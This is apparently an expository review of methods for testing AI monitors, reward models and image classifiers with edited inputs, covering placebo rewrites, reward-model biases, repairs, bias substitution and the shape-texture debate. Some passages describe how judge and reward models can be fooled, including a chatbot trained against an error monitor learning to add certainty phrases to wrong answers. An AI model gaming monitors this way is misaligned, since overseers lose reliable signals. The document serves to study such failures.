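The simplest check is to confirm that the edit worked. People or a separate model can rate the attribute in each version without seeing the other version. A numerical scale is better than a yes or no because it would show that "disappointing" is much more negative than the original answer about soup. Researchers can also check whether the model under test registers the change. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender of patients and then asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in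 87% and 96% of cases, so the models had usually picked up the edit. Rating the target attribute can't detect unintended changes to other attributes, as the edits to the restaurant reviews show.

Experimenters can look for unintended changes by measuring other attributes before and after the edit, such as length, reading level, typos, layout and the number of factual claims. Comparing the whole distribution as well as the average works best, because a model that lengthens half the answers and shortens the other half may leave the mean length unchanged. This check misses changes to any attribute the experimenters didn't measure. Limits on word overlap also miss small edits with large consequences, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent".

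Many researchers ask a judge model whether the two versions mean the same thing. Kaliutau tested this check by planting one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always". Four judge models saw each passage either with only that change or with the surrounding text reworded as well. The altered sentence was identical in both cases, and the judges should have rejected every version. The table shows how many of their valid responses were mistaken approvals.

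| Judge model | Planted change only | Surrounding text also reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

A judge model that catches almost every isolated change may therefore miss many of them in a full rewrite, which is where experimenters need it. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash mentioned the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its explanation but still approved the passage. The checklist listed points for the judges to compare one by one, such as qualifications, frequency and scope. It helped a great deal, but Kaliutau didn't test it on fully reworded passages that kept their meaning, and it might lead judges to reject many of those too.

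### Placebo rewrites

A placebo rewrite changes the wording but leaves the target attribute as it was. If it affects the monitor as much as the real edit does, the experimenter has no evidence that the attribute matters. Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, which would look like gender bias if paraphrasing one sentence had not changed 14.1%.

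They then reanalysed a published study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on two Llama models. When they compared the edits with paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for exaggerated language on the smaller model. Running the same prompt repeatedly, to measure the model's random variation, was a weaker control. The edit's effect exceeded this random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

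The placebo must change about as much text as the real edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 60% of the text instead of 5%, the share of answers that flipped on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore hide the effect of a one-word edit, and a light one would make an extensive rewrite look more important than it is.

Counting how many answers change also ignores direction. Paraphrasing may raise and lower scores about equally, while changing an attribute may shift them consistently one way. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3 32B decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making a biography female flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing it did, but lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. For a monitor that returns a number, the experimenter should therefore compare the average signed change after editing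 the attribute with that after paraphrasing.

A null result against a placebo doesn't prove that the attribute has no effect. Placebo paraphrases can slightly alter the meaning, which inflates the baseline that the attribute's effect is compared with. The reanalysed study had only 100 medical cases, which may be too few to detect a small effect. A placebo also can't control for off-target changes that occur only when the target attribute changes. For example, if the rewriting model makes an answer formal whenever it adds hedges, a placebo paraphrase that adds no hedges won't include that change in formality.

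With RATE, comparing the original with the rewrite of its rewrite can serve as a placebo test, because both have the same attribute value. Reber and colleagues did this after rewriting the sentiment of chatbot answers and found that the distribution of scores had clearly shifted. Such a shift shows that the rewriting model's off-target changes affect the monitor's scores, and that comparing the original with a single rewrite would be misleading. The absence of a shift is weaker evidence, since several off-target changes may have cancelled each other out.

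### Blind readers and text-only classifiers

Human readers can find differences that nobody thought to measure. The experimenter shows them both versions in random order, without naming the attribute or saying which one was edited, and asks them to list every difference. Readers who know the purpose of the test are likely to look only for the intended change.

Having people review the variants works better for estimating how common unintended changes are than for deciding which pairs to discard. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed the meaning of a claim, but disagreed about which claims had changed. Readers may also overlook patterns that are visible only across many texts, such as a slight preference for certain words. A monitor trained on millions of examples could respond to these patterns.

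A simple classifier can look for such patterns. The experimenter trains it to tell originals from rewrites by their words and punctuation alone, then tests it on new answers. Both versions of an answer should be in the training set or both in the test set, so that the classifier isn't tested on an answer whose other version it has already seen. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no consistent trace of editing. A value near 1 means it found one, and the monitor might be responding to that trace too. A word-counting classifier, for example, separated Noël's test prompts almost perfectly.

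The comparison must keep the target attribute constant, because otherwise the classifier can succeed just by detecting the attribute. The experimenter can compare originals with their twice-rewritten versions. To look for changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite, the experimenter can instead compare hedged with unhedged rewrites after deleting the hedging phrases from both. This is harder for an attribute like helpfulness, which has no fixed set of words to delete.

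The classifier finds differences but can't show whether the monitor uses them. GPT-4o's rewrites may be easy to recognise by their punctuation, but this doesn't affect the results if the monitor ignores punctuation. A classifier that only counts words will also miss a change in the order of an argument, which an activation probe may respond to.

Discarding the variants that fail these checks improves the remaining pairs, but it also changes which answers the result applies to. If the rewriting model fails mostly on long technical answers, the remaining pairs will mostly contain short, simple ones. The experimenter should therefore report how many variants failed and compare the originals of the discarded variants with the other originals. The experimenter should also set the criteria before looking at the monitor's scores, because someone who has seen the scores may be tempted to reject only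 the pairs that gave an unwelcome result.

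## Interpreting the results for reward models and judge models

When a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. The difference in score isn't enough to tell which, because responding to an attribute is a fault only if the monitor should respond differently. A monitor of factual errors clearly shouldn't respond to the word "definitely", but a reward model is supposed to reflect everything that makes an answer good. The experimenter therefore has to decide how the reward model should respond to the attribute being tested.

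Correctness is one option. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, don't demand that reward models ignore length, only that extra length never leads them to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. For hedging they require the order

R(correct) ≥ R(correct, hedged) ≥ R(wrong, hedged) ≥ R(wrong),

where R is the score. A reward model may therefore deduct points for hedging a correct answer but not for hedging a wrong one. This standard only works for questions with answers that someone can check. Human preference covers any question, but people can have bad taste. If most people enjoy flattery, a reward model that favours flattery meets the standard.

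### Preference rate and disagreement with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses the human standard and two measures. For each of N pairs, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the altered version, which has more of the attribute, and 0 if it doesn't. Let hᵢ be the same for the majority of human raters. Then

preference rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

disagreement rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

The paper calls these skew and miscalibration. A model's preference rate should be compared with the human rate, which may be far from 50%. But equal rates don't imply agreement. If a model and a group of people each choose the longer answer in half of the pairs, for unrelated reasons, they will disagree on about half of the pairs. More generally, if the model's rate is m and the human rate is h, unrelated choices lead to a disagreement rate of m(1 − h) + h(1 − m).

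### Five attributes, four reward models and three judges

The study covered length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, using 100 queries for each. The queries for the first three came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, following RATE.

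Three people judged each pair. Four open reward models scored the answers, and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data.

Judged against human choices, the reward models' preference for length is a bigger fault than their preference for structure. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about equally often, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs. That is not much lower than the 18.8% disagreement expected if their choices were unrelated and each favored structure at the same rate as here.

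The jargon results show why the human rate is necessary. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%, and the two disagreed on more than 50% of pairs. Without the human rate, the models' 47.5% would look like indifference to jargon. For sycophancy, the reward models and people had similar preference rates but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. The judge models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

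Averaged over the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The mean correlation between the amount of an attribute and preference was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so on average the models favoured the attributes and people slightly disliked them. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which the paper describes by calling the attributes nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

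Some of the pairs may not isolate the attribute. The instruction for vague answers also asks for a wider range of topics, so a reward model that favours broad coverage would appear to favour vagueness. The appendix's instruction for removing structure instead asks GPT-4o to delete language that agrees with the user, which may be a misprint. If the researchers used the instruction as printed, the base versions probably kept their lists, and the 89.5% measures something other than structure.

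### What 100 queries can show

The standard error of a preference rate p from n queries is √(p(1 − p)/n). For length, this is √(0.601 × 0.399/100) = 0.049, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The data are therefore barely enough to distinguish a preference for longer answers from indifference. Using four reward models on 100 queries doesn't give 400 independent observations, because all four scored the same pairs and had the same training data.

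The difference from people is much clearer, at 26.4 percentage points with a confidence interval from about 13 to 40. These intervals should be slightly wider, because the researchers dropped ties and split votes, which left 85 to 98 pairs per attribute. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many queries, and estimating a rate of 60% to within 3 points would take about 1,000 queries.

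The human majority is also a noisy standard. The researchers' measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random would average ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so another three people might often have chosen differently. Even an ideal reward model would sometimes disagree with such labels. A better baseline than zero would be how often a second panel of three people disagrees with the first.

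Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%. But the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, and they knew what the study was about.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a reward model uses jargon as a shortcut, training it on pairs in which jargon doesn't help should bring its choices closer to people's. The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data for a possible source of the shortcuts. When only one answer was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

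To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, and included some ordinary examples when the attribute was structure or jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Attribute | Change in preference rate | Change in disagreement rate | 95% interval for disagreement |
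| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The lower preference rates are weak evidence for the diagnosis. In the new pairs, the answer with the attribute was always the rejected one, so even an unbiased reward model would have learned to avoid it. Disagreement with people is a better test, and it fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Nearly all of that drop came from vagueness and jargon. If the five results are independent, the interval for the average drop runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

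After the repair, the reward models chose longer answers much less often, which brought them closer to the human rate, but the number of pairs on which they disagreed with people hardly changed. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement increased. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured these attributes more than people did. That fits the diagnosis, although both increases are within the margin of error.

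The repaired reward models may also have learned to reject only GPT-4o's way of being vague, rather than vagueness in general, because GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, using the same instruction. Testing the models on vague answers written by people or another language model would help to rule this out.

In Crome, the training method of Srivastava and colleagues, the edited answers are better or worse on an attribute that should matter, such as factuality. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The loss for a tie is

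−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ). It is lowest when Δ = 0, so training pushes the two scores together.

The researchers compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, on three base models and two types of reward model. Crome's average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher. The best result rose from 82.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy improved on safety and reasoning in all six comparisons but fell slightly on ordinary chat in five.

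In one version, Crome also did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit in reWordBench, which tests reward models on rewritten inputs. Its accuracy there was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to such edits remained. Crome's gains show that counterfactual pairs are useful training data, but they can't confirm that a reward model relied on length or jargon, because Crome doesn't target a particular shortcut.

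### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. They found a direction for each attribute by subtracting average activations, as in the probes that Noël tested, and scaled it to a vector p of length 1. For each new answer with activations h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This worked well for length in maths problems. One recent reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Removing the length direction raised the second figure to 75.5%. An older reward model had the opposite bias. It scored the correct answer higher 49.5% of the time when that answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Developers had trained the newer models not to favour length, and Fein and colleagues think this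 overcorrected the bias. A length bias found in one reward model may therefore be reversed in a newer one.

The method also reduced the effect of hedging. Before the repair, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the repair, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

The results for sycophancy were inconsistent. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often each reward model agreed with it, separating wrong suggestions on questions the model had got right without a suggestion from correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong. Across five models and four datasets, removing the agreement direction significantly reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in 12 of 20 cases, but it also significantly reduced agreement with correct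 suggestions in 17 of 20. In the worst case, on maths problems, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Users are often right, so agreement with them is some evidence that an answer is correct. A test that includes only mistaken users would count many of these repairs as successes. A test of sycophancy should therefore vary both whether the user is right and whether the answer agrees, since the two interact. A failed repair does not refute the diagnosis of sycophancy. All five reward models did favor wrong suggestions, but the direction the researchers removed also carried useful information.

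### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A repair can also succeed on the attribute it targets and cause a problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

adjusted reward = R − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

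where tokens are words or parts of words. They ran the training four times for each λ of 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the AUROC with which confidence separated correct from wrong answers fell from 0.72 to 0.65. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level from before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

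Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so when a model is trained to be brief, dropping hedges can raise its reward in two ways. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. Shorter answers also leave less room for working out a fact, which could reduce accuracy even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. Repeating the training with a reward model that lacks this bias would help to separate the explanations.

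Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found a smaller sign of the same problem. They used reward models to label preference data, then trained the language model Gemma 2 9B on the labels. With one reward model, a length penalty made the trained model's answers 22% shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. With another, the penalty shortened the answers without adding exclamation marks. Substitution may therefore depend on what else a reward model favours.

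Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the test answers, the reward model and the correction the same, and varies only the language model that is later trained on the corrected rewards. Depending on that model, true quality can rise or fall, and other attributes may or may not shift. The test gives the same result every time because it doesn't include the answers the model writes after training. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

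A published correction for length shows how a fixed test can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that had been. Choosing the best of several answers means comparing answers to the same question, so the overall correlation was the wrong thing to check.

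A paired test can still give a correct estimate of one attribute's effect, but it can't show that removing this effect will improve the answers of a model trained on the corrected scores. To check that, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the output. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough of these measurements to rule out substitution.

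### Explaining a single decision

An average effect doesn't explain why a reward model preferred one particular answer to another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) looks for edits that would have reversed the decision. GPT-4o writes 15 worse versions of the preferred answer and 15 better versions of the rejected one, each aimed at a different attribute, such as clarity or harmlessness. An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. A semifactual might show, for example, that the model would still have preferred the same answer if it had been less clear.

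In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asked who owned a phone number. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the answer that withheld private information. Making that answer less assertive or less appropriate in tone reversed the older model's preference. The newer model's preference changed only when the answer was made less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice. This conclusion fits the newer model's training data, which included a dataset about harmful requests.

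Whether an edit reverses a decision also depends on how close the decision was. If making an answer less polite always lowers its score by 0.3 points, the edit will reverse a decision with a margin of 0.2 but not one with a margin of 2. Jiang and colleagues summarise a model's sensitivity by the share of decisions that an edit reverses. This share depends on both the size of the edit's effect and the closeness of the decisions, so a reward model with many narrow margins will look sensitive even to edits that change its scores only slightly.

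Off-target changes matter more in a single decision, because there are no other pairs to average them out. In another example, a reward model scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights higher after GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful. The disrespect or some other change in the rewrite might have raised the score. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two larger reward models, so it is worth investigating. A paired test of disrespectful wording on several hundred refusals could show whether the pattern is general.

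## What studies of shortcut learning show about constructed test inputs

Researchers can disagree for years about what a test measured, even when the test was large and careful. The best-documented case comes from image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects by shape or by texture, such as fur or skin. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If texture predicts most of the labels there, a network can score well without learning shapes, and texture is a shortcut in the same way as tone or length.

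The researchers first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. People recognised far more of these than the networks did. But the networks had never seen silhouettes or line drawings in training, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The main experiment therefore kept both cues and made them disagree. The researchers used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to ten people and four CNNs. The instructions told people that there was no right answer. The result was a single number,

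shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of images classified by shape and nₜ the number classified by texture. Images that received neither label don't count.

| Observer | Decisions by shape |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated several objections. They used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise the cat before its texture was changed. They asked ten other people to ignore shape and choose by texture, and these people still often chose by shape. They also retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and it became more accurate on images with most kinds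 of synthetic corruption, such as added noise. The researchers concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet and not from the design of the networks.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, supported that conclusion using more natural training images. They added colour distortion, blur and noise to ImageNet photographs, cropped them less severely and trained for longer. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that a network's later layers held more information about shape than its decisions reflected. A network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict may therefore still represent the shape.

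### How much of each cue the image contains

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance had produced the bias. They used the original conflict images and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and changed only the images.

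| Change to the images | Shape bias | Images classified by either cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Background replaced by a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Background made white | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |

The same network thus went from classifying mostly by texture to classifying mostly by shape. The white background also makes the outline stand out, so this edit strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. Shrinking the object shifts the balance further toward shape, because halving its width and height halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter.

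Wolff and Wolff trained small networks on artificial pictures containing three shapes, three textures and four colours. The networks relied most on whichever features covered the most pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed which of them the networks relied on more.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't overturn the original comparison, because people saw the same textured backgrounds as the networks and still chose by shape. Geirhos and colleagues had also run a version without textured backgrounds, filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The networks' texture bias was weaker in that version but didn't disappear. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette loses the contours inside an object, which are part of its shape. Neither side can say what a fair ratio of shape to texture would be, because shape and texture have no common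 unit.

The human side of the comparison also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a series of images. For the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shape but only 0.29 on texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may have chosen shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. That would also explain why the people asked to choose by texture often failed to.

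Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This matters in practice when developers compress a network by storing its numbers less precisely. On the conflict images, compressed networks appeared to rely more and more on shape, even as their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. On a new set of images, their ability to recognise both cues declined, and a ratio can rise because one ability declines faster than the other.

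The new set shows each cue separately, using ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. On these images, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The new images are easier to recognise, but they don't measure which cue a network favours when the two conflict, because each image shows only one. The result also depends on which twenty categories the researchers selected.

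### Removing one cue at a time

When cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network hardly relies on it for ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore returned to removing cues. They damaged one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a paw or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three networks retained.

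| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mostly on local shape. The two teams disagree less about whether the bias is inherent than their papers' titles suggest, since Geirhos and colleagues had already traced it to the training data. The newer results also confirm how much the data matter, as networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

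The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. The researchers found that, at nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that used both cues equally would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which ordinary photographs don't have, and these may cause some of the loss.

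### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They show that the earlier measures can't do this: moving a picture sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its score for preserved shape, although anyone can still recognise the object. What matters is how much information about the category each edit destroys. To estimate this, they described every image by a fixed set of visual features and calculated

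J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories).

A high J means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an edit is then

damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images).

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. The researchers blurred pictures to reduce texture and bent them to disrupt shape, varying the strength of each change, and compared accuracy at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs retained less accuracy under the blurring than under the bending, so they appeared to depend more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

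The study also replaced both editing methods, so the reversal may not come from the matching. Even without matching, at one fixed setting of the blur and one of the distortion, four of the five CNNs did worse under the blur. ResNet-50, for instance, retained 64% of its accuracy under the blur and 72% under the distortion. The blur also removes shape as well as texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a similar blur left 66% of the shape, while their edge-preserving filter left 80%. Applying the damage scale to the original filter and shuffle would show whether calibration alone changes the result.

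Another limitation of the damage scale is that it depends on the chosen features. If those features are more or less sensitive to fine patterns than a CNN is, two edits with equal damage on the scale won't be equally damaging to the network. Jiang, Luo and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the edits, models, images and features they used.

All of these experiments use altered images, and none shows that texture causes mistakes on unaltered photographs. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) looked for that evidence in ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. It reports that over 90% of these photographs contain a texture other than the dominant one for the object's true category. But the method identifies the texture from the network's own output, by finding the texture images to which the network responds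 most similarly. If the network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, the method will therefore tend to assign it a texture that the network associates with honeycombs, whatever caused the mistake. In a check on ordinary ImageNet photographs, people chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The method therefore detects something real, but the 90% figure is weak evidence that texture caused the errors.

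### Why conflict and removal can rank cues differently

The two kinds of test can disagree even if both are perfectly accurate. Imagine an error monitor that compares each answer with a source document and also takes its tone into account:

- It adds 2 points if the answer contradicts the source and subtracts 2 if it agrees.
- It adds 3 points for a phrase of doubt and subtracts 3 for a phrase of certainty.
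- It flags the answer if the total is above zero, passes it if the total is below zero, and guesses if the total is exactly zero.

Half of the answers are wrong. One answer in five contains a phrase that expresses doubt if the answer is wrong and certainty if it is correct. The monitor classifies every answer correctly.

For a conflict test, the experimenter adds a phrase of certainty to wrong answers and a phrase of doubt to correct ones. The totals are 2 − 3 = −1 and −2 + 3 = +1, so tone determines every result, and the monitor passes the wrong answers and flags the correct ones. In one removal test, the experimenter deletes all the phrases. Every answer still scores +2 or −2, and accuracy stays at 100%. In another, the experimenter keeps the phrases but hides the source, so the monitor can use only tone, which settles one answer in five. It guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.2 ×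 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

| Test | Tone | Agreement with the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict: share of decisions that follow the cue | 100% | 0% |
| Removal: accuracy lost without the cue | 0 points | 40 points |

Tone affects the monitor more than the source does when both are present, but tone is seldom present. The removal test better shows what the monitor relies on in ordinary use. The conflict test matters more if a developer plans to train a chatbot against the monitor, because the chatbot could learn to add "definitely" to its wrong answers.

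Removing cues one at a time can also make every cue look unimportant. If all the answers in the example contained an appropriate phrase, the monitor could rely on either cue alone, so removing just one would not lower its accuracy. Its accuracy would fall to chance only if both were removed. This is an interaction, and detecting it requires a factorial design. Burgert and colleagues ran such a check by removing two cues at once. Their networks did best when only shape remained, did worse with only texture, and failed almost completely with only colour.

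*The Shape of Events* (2026) applies a conflict test and a shuffling test to the same image models and calls the tests "complementary rather than interchangeable". Although the conflict test results moved strongly towards shape, the paper claims only that the models' preference shifted, not that they had stopped relying on texture.

### Small edits that change the right answer

Researchers who study language models have mostly used another kind of constructed input, made with a small edit that changes the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit items from ten existing test sets. One edit changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so the final phrase describes how they demanded the talks instead of who the talks were with. An original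 and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every version right.

The edits lowered the scores on all ten test sets. BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the edited ones. It got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. A program that analyses grammar did much worse on phrases like "with great urgency". It got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right, and got every sentence right in only 17.3% of the contrast sets. It seems to have learned which word usually goes with "with" and hardly changed its choice when the rest of the phrase changed.

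An edited item may be harder than the original, so the researchers had people take the tests too. On film reviews, people's accuracy barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On the Quoref reading test, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that some of the model's decline on Quoref came from harder questions. Anyone who tests a judge model with edited answers can run the same check.

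Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure proves that the model doesn't follow the right rule near that item, but a model can pass without following it, because nobody can write every possible variation.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used such edits for training as well as testing. They paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and negative ones into positive, without unnecessary changes. A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 original reviews, correctly classified 80% of original reviews but only 51% of revised ones, about the same as guessing. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 83.7% of original reviews and 87.3% of revised ones. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" had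 predicted the rating in the original reviews. The editors left them in place, so in the combined data each word appeared with both ratings and no longer predicted either.

The fall to 51% does not measure how much the classifier needed those words, because the revised reviews contain conflicting evidence. The edited words express the new opinion, while the rest of the text still points to the old one. Kaushik and colleagues also trained the classifier on reviews from which they had deleted the passages that editors changed. It then classified only 57.8% of the originals correctly, so the remaining words were only weakly useful on their own. The conflict affected BERT much less, reducing its accuracy only from 87.4% to 82.2%. BERT could also distinguish original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the editing had left traces.

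Later studies of this training method were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested it on a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary new ones, and could make models less robust on difficult test items. The paper still recommends such edits for evaluation.

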